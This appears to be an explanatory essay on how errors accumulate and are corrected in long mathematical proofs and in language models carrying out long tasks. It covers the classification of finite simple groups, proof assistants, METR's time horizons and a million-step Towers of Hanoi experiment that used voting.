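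Geoff Mason announced a classification of the quasithin groups in about 1980 but never published it. Michael Aschbacher writes in *Quasithin Groups* that Mason distributed a long manuscript slowly, section by section, and that people took many years to realise it was incomplete. Aschbacher had written a treatment that began where Mason's manuscript stopped and assumed that Mason's results were right, so checking Aschbacher's pages alone would not have revealed the gap.

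Aschbacher and Stephen Smith wrote a new proof for the quasithin groups, which took them seven years and two books, according to Plus Magazine. They published its more than 1,000 pages in 2004, 23 years after the date Gorenstein gave for the completion of the classification proof. Aschbacher wrote that as far as he knew this closed the last gap, so "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem".

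### Whether the remaining errors matter

In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) accepts that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such an argument is a proof. Group theorists usually answer that the errors can be repaired. Walter Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected any errors to be minor or "local", meaning correctable by existing methods, and did not expect any to lead to new simple groups.

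The record mostly supports Feit, though more on the theorem than on its proof. In a 2004 extract reprinted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that people had quickly eliminated most of the gaps found over the previous twenty years, and that only one had caused serious difficulty. Closing that gap added no groups to the list of finite simple groups, but a gap of 1,000 pages in a proof is hard to call minor.

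Even if each error in the theorem's proof is unlikely to be fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal can be high. If the proof contains 1,000 errors, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being impossible to repair, the probability that all of them can be repaired is only 37%. For that probability to reach 95%, each error's chance of being impossible to repair would have to be about one in 20,000. No one has measured this chance, so confidence in the theorem has to come partly from other sources.

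Gorenstein argued that many people had worked on simple groups from different directions, and that every important possibility had come up too often for them all to overlook it. The argument is reasonable if their methods would have missed different possibilities. But the group theorists formed a close network and shared techniques and unpublished papers, so a group that was hard for one of them to find may have been hard for all. When David Goldschmidt asked John Thompson, a leading contributor, to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a group they had missed, Thompson said he would have no chance.

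A missing group could also affect more of the proof than the step containing the error. The message *finite simple groups*, which a specialist sent to a mailing list in 2008, remarks that even a whole missing family would come from some particular local error. Solomon explains that the proof deals with a group by assuming that all the simple groups contained in it are already on the list. This is valid because the smallest missing group would contain only known simple groups. But if a group were missing, mathematicians would also have to reconsider larger groups that might contain it, much as someone calculating by hand has to redo the steps that used a wrong figure.

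### Why mathematicians can often repair a proof

Suppose a long proof needs the fact that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The author factors the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) and claims that, of three consecutive numbers, exactly one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. This is wrong, because 2, 3 and 4 include two even numbers. But the argument needs only one even number, so changing "exactly one is even" to "at least one is even" repairs it. The author could instead try the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. Substituting them for n gives 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6.

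The rest of the proof uses only the fact that n³ − n is a multiple of 6, so the later pages can stay as they are regardless of how the author derived it.

Someone calculating by hand who finds the right number by another method still has to redo every step that used the wrong number. Delaunay would have had to do this after his faulty addition.

A mistake in a proof does less damage than one in a long computation only if the statement at the faulty step is true. It often is, because mathematicians have usually tested it on examples or have other reasons to expect it. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematical Practice*, argues that if a proof has only repairable mistakes, mathematicians with enough time and energy should reach a correct one after a finite number of rounds of checking and correction. On this view, mathematicians can make mistakes as long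 as they eventually correct or reject faulty proofs.

Replacing a flawed proof with a correct one can take a very long time, even when the theorem is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally published a proof in 1977, and they needed a computer to check the large number of cases.

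A very long proof may contain hundreds of harmless errors, but even a short one can contain an error that can't be repaired. For centuries, leading mathematicians from Ptolemy to Legendre tried to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other postulates. De Millo and colleagues note that many of these attempts were short and elegant. All of them were wrong, because the postulate doesn't follow from the others.

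Repairing a proof also requires people who understand it. The blog post *Last Person Standing* (2009) reports an estimate that Inna Capdeboscq was the youngest of the few people able to repair any gap in the classification, and that within twenty years she would be the only one not retired. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof "fixable" if experts could easily correct its errors without substantial new mathematics. By this definition, an unchanged proof can stop being fixable when the experts who understand it die.

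### The second proof

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a simpler and more complete version of the proof in 1982. They planned to gather results scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited unpublished work. They expected this version to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages. In 2018 Solomon hoped that all twelve volumes would be finished by 2023, but according to *Classifying the groups of order pq in Lean* (2025), only ten had appeared by January 2025.

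The second version is a useful check on the first, but it isn't independent. It has some of the same authors, and it relies on Aschbacher and Smith's work for the quasithin groups, so any error there affects both.

Solomon and his colleagues also have to avoid circular reasoning. Solomon gives an example of a result that would help with one of the last unfinished cases. Two other mathematicians have proved something more general, but their proof relies on the classification theorem, so he and his colleagues can't use it. If someone used it by accident, every step might still follow correctly from a published theorem, and a reader would find the mistake only by tracing what each theorem depended on.

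### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. The writer breaks the argument into small steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. One common rule lets the writer go from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Bundy, Jamnik and Fugard note in *What is a proof* that computers can easily check such steps, and that postgraduate students could have done so before there were computers. Turing's person with paper could therefore check each step without understanding the proof.

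Writing proofs formally takes much more work. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even if the writer could assume set theory and elementary analysis. At 40 lines a page and a minute a line, one person working full time could check the proof in about eight months.

Checking also tolerates human mistakes better than calculating does, because a reader who wrongly objects to a sound step does not change the proof. Suppose that a million-step proof has ten faulty steps, and that a reader misses 1% of faulty steps and wrongly objects to 1% of sound ones. If two people read it independently, there is only about a 0.1% chance that they both miss the same faulty step. They will also raise about 20,000 false alarms, but someone can recheck those steps, which adds little to the two million checks. For a calculation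 of the same length, the workers would need a voting margin of four and about four million attempts.

De Millo and colleagues thought formal checking of computer programs was bound to fail because nobody could read the proofs or discuss them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* that they had made some excellent observations but had wrongly presented the only choices as ignoring formal checking or having completely unrealistic hopes for it.

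People have since completed formal mathematical proofs that are far too long to read comfortably. One is of the odd order theorem, a part of the classification of finite simple groups that Feit and Thompson first proved in 255 pages. Under this theorem, any simple group with an odd number of elements must have a prime number of elements. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) reports that Georges Gonthier and his collaborators finished checking a proof of it in the Coq proof assistant in 2012.

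Their project took six years. At the same rate per page, the 3,000 to 4,000 pages of the second classification proof would take 70 to 95 years. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the team's effort went into general results that later projects can reuse.

The checking program could also have a mistake, which brings back Hume's regress of checks. In practice, the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof, can be small enough for people to inspect, and others can write a separate kernel to check the same proof. The rest of the software can be unreliable without letting a false proof through.

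### Formal proofs of the classification in 2026

In January 2025, *Classifying the groups of order pq in Lean* described formalising the whole classification of finite simple groups as "far out of reach". By August 2026, a project had begun formalising it in the proof assistant Lean, using a method described in *FormaTheoria* (2026) for building large formal theories from published mathematics. The project's public summary lists the odd order theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, another important part of the proof, as complete. Yawara Ishida has separately reported a Lean proof of the odd order theorem.

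Programs already write some of the formal proofs. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* describes a public collection of certificates for 14 of the 26 sporadic groups. A certificate is data, such as the factors of a large number, that makes a claim easy to check. An outside program produces each certificate, and Lean then checks that the group has the stated size and is simple. The outside program can use any method, however complicated or unreliable, because a bad certificate fails the check.

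These certificates establish that particular groups belong on the list, which is the easier half of the problem. Most of the classification's thousands of pages are needed for the harder half, which is to show that no other groups belong. The two completed theorems are only a small part of that harder half.

### Checking a proof and finding one

In the same way, a much stronger mind could write out a formal proof, and a slow mind could check the lines by hand without having to trust the author.

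Being able to check a proof would not enable the slow mind to find it. If a proof has 100 lines and there are ten permitted moves at each line, a checker examines 100 moves, but someone searching blindly might have to try up to 10^100 sequences. Mathematicians avoid most of this search because they can tell which moves are promising. The slow mind could acquire that judgement only if the stronger mind's way of choosing moves were also written out as a procedure, and following that procedure might take far longer than checking the resulting proof.

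The checker may not learn much about the subject either. De Millo and colleagues quote Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one name, as saying that verifying each step of a proof is not enough to understand it. The reader also has to see why the author chose that chain of steps over others. A slow mind could therefore know that a theorem is true and still be unable to prove a similar one.

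### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. In every group, the one-element subgroup and the group itself are "normal" subgroups. A simple group has more than one element and no other normal subgroups. If someone writing the formal definition forgot to allow for those two and required a simple group to have no normal subgroups at all, no group would meet the definition. The statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be true for any list, even an empty one, and the proof assistant would accept a proof of it only a few lines long.

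Repeating the check with a second kernel would not reveal the mistake, because that kernel would receive the same definition. De Millo and colleagues quote the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who raised a similar difficulty when he asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness matched his vague intuitive idea of it.

People can at least test a definition on familiar cases. If no group met a definition of "simple", they would find out as soon as they tried to prove that the known simple group with 60 elements met it. The same test would miss a definition that wrongly excluded only a few unfamiliar groups. The classification is especially open to such mistakes because, as Habgood-Coote and Tanswell note, even stating the theorem precisely takes substantial mathematics. Sources also differ over whether to count the Tits group as a 27th sporadic group, so a formal list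 with 26 sporadic groups is right only if it includes the Tits group elsewhere.

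## Language models on very long tasks

Like human computers, language models sometimes make mistakes on steps they usually get right. Researchers can give a model a million small steps and check every answer, which would be impractical with people. They can therefore test the theory of error correction on much longer chains of steps than those in the experiments with people.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

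In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

All but the two smallest of the seven models got almost every first step right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

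The error rate also rose during a run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so the rise was not just old errors being carried forward. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone caused some of the decline. The model made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers.

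Length alone barely reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters, but earlier mistakes still did. One likely reason is that models are trained to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum.

Earlier mistakes had no such effect on the Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before they answer, even when every answer in the history was wrong. These models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Hiding the earlier turns from the other models also helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

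Sinha and colleagues then asked the leading models of 2025 to add up many numbers in a single turn, and looked for the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the per-step error rate this would imply if errors were independent and the models never corrected them:

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
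| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

Even GPT-5's implied error rate per step is about 2,000 times too high for a 95% chance of getting a million steps right. In preliminary tests, majority voting on a model's output made the lists only slightly longer, though voting only after many steps is a weak method anyway.

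### Ord's constant failure rate

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents (language models that can use a computer) can complete. A task's length is the time people take when METR has them do it, and most of the tasks are in software. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

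The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the formula for a run of steps without errors, with minutes in place of steps.

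With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR measured horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below Ord's prediction.

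Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, was further from a constant failure rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Noise could explain part of the gap, because METR had few long tasks. But a constant rate would fit the 27 minutes only if the 50% horizon were 84 minutes, less than a third of the estimate.

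METR (2026) has since re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results mostly fall within the earlier margins of error. By May 2026 the longest 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

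2^(−(t/h)^c),

where h is the 50% horizon. If c is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if c is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of c were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

If c were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. Matching the measured 27 minutes would require a c of about 0.48. Yet the estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents, which puzzled Ord. He also pointed out that this curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, but METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. We can therefore learn little from the data about very high success rates, which matter most for long chains.

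The failure rate can also seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant on every task, but its 80% horizon is 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. The long tasks it completes are mostly the easier ones, so the agent seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer.

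Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if METR's curve gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the curve exactly. So could a mixture of tasks on which the failure rate rises. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 is therefore no evidence that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

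If the failure rate on each task is constant, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task of the same difficulty per hour. The horizon for succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once, even if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

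This suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, perhaps because errors accumulate. But it could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for an agent grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. There was some evidence against a falling rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data, but in the newer data this evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

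Zhao's conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data, such as that difficulty per hour is distributed the same way in short and long tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and writing.

Zhao also cites a finding that when an agent tried the same task several times, all of its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, which matters for anyone relying on repeated attempts.

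### A million steps without an error

The experiment by Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier researchers had asked leading models to solve the whole puzzle in one go. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

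Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move:

1. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model had to give the move and the new position, which went into the prompt for the next call. This is much like Turing's worker, who does one step and leaves a note for the next worker. No call included the long record of earlier answers, so past mistakes could not make later ones more likely in the way Sinha and colleagues found. As the researchers added disks, the error rate stayed about the same.

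They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Some more advanced models made fewer mistakes, but their higher price per answer would have outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. The small model got roughly one step in 1,000 wrong, so a voting margin of three was enough, and most steps needed only three votes.

The researchers also discarded any answer that was too long or not in the required format, and asked again. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position and then kept repeating the same arguments. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same steps, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

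The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One success is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed, but the votes provide more evidence. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell by a steady proportion each round, as the theory predicts.

### The step that took 18 votes

Some steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. Step 10,241 took 18 votes before the right answer led by three. The other votes were split between two wrong answers, so the right answer must have received only eight, nine or ten. If the model had been wrong one time in 1,000 on every step, the chance of this happening anywhere in the job would have been less than one in a trillion.

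Both wrong answers came from the same misreading. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. The model sometimes took disk 14 for the top one and decided to move disk 13 onto it. It then wrote 13 at the beginning of the list in one wrong answer and at the end in the other. Only exactly matching answers counted as the same vote, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. If they had all gone to one answer, the result would have been close to a coin toss. When the researchers later drew more answers, the right one's lead kept growing.

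Before the main run, the researchers tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This could not rule out repeated errors on up to about one step in 3,000, or about 350 steps in the whole puzzle. The full run was a much stronger test. It shows that there was no step in this puzzle where the model was much more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one.

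The puzzle suited the method well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had exactly one right answer, and the steps were all similar. The researchers, most of whom work at a laboratory of the technology company Cognizant, present the method as an alternative to building ever larger models. They acknowledge that the main open question is whether people or models can break important problems into small enough steps.

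They also tried a version in which the model itself breaks up a problem and votes on how to do so. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in their test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The results are preliminary, and people already know how to break up multiplication.

### Mistakes that different models share

A second model could in principle catch mistakes that the first one repeats, just as using a second formula exposed the error in Shanks's value of π. But different models often make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

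*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong and reports substantial agreement on the wrong answers. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so a panel of the best models may offer less protection than expected. Part of this pattern may come from the questions, since those that good models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

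*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven, some model had the right answer but was outvoted.

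Voting worked for the Towers of Hanoi because most of the errors were slips, which the model did not repeat when it answered again. A model that is wrong about the law will probably give the same wrong answer next time, and other models may have learned the same mistake from similar texts.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

When votes don't help, a model may still be able to test each answer and try again until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) says this appeals because a model with a perfect checker can keep trying until it gets the right answer. But the available checkers for programming and reasoning are imperfect, and a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

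Suppose that a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and that the model keeps trying until an answer passes. If each attempt is right with probability p, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Chance that an attempt is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a weak model with unlimited attempts will still be less reliable than a strong model with the same checker. If the model can't solve the problem at all, extra attempts do harm, because they raise the chance that at least one wrong answer passes the checker. That chance is 64% after 20 attempts and 99.4% after 100.

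Voting on the answers that pass would help if the checker's mistakes were random, but not if the same wrong answer passed every time, as a faulty program does when no test covers the fault.

Even an imperfect checker can be useful on small steps. On step 10,241, both wrong answers put disk 13 on a peg with smaller disks, which the rules forbid. Someone who checked only that the disks on each peg were in order of size would have rejected both immediately. But that check would pass an answer that moved the smallest disk in the wrong direction, which is legal, so the votes would still be needed.

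### What carries over to people

The voting formula applies to people as well as models. At a 1% error rate, about ten times the small model's, people would need a margin of four and about 4.3 million answers to solve the 20-disk puzzle. If each answer took half a minute, that would be about 36,000 hours of work. Four people voting at the same time could finish in a little over four years of full-time work, plus the time to compare their answers.

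Repetition is harder to arrange with people than with language models. Each call to a model starts with no memory of earlier calls, but a person who repeats a step may remember the first answer, or see it on the page and copy it. An office would have to give the step to different people and keep their sheets apart, as Maskelyne tried to do.

An office could also discard suspicious work, such as a sheet that took unusually long or was laid out wrongly. Human errors can be concentrated enough to make this worthwhile, as they were at Dangassa. But the length limit that worked for gpt-4.1-mini has no obvious equivalent for clerks, because a slow clerk may be either confused or just careful.

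The rise in errors during a run may not carry over to people at all. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task with practice, and the clerks in the Philippine vaccine trial took months to reach a steady error rate. People also get tired, unlike models.

METR's data seem to show that people's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer. Ord noticed that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. However, the figures combine people of different ability and tasks of different difficulty, and either could produce the same pattern. METR's tasks also require people to work out what to do, so a failure may not be the kind of slip someone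 would make when following a rule book.
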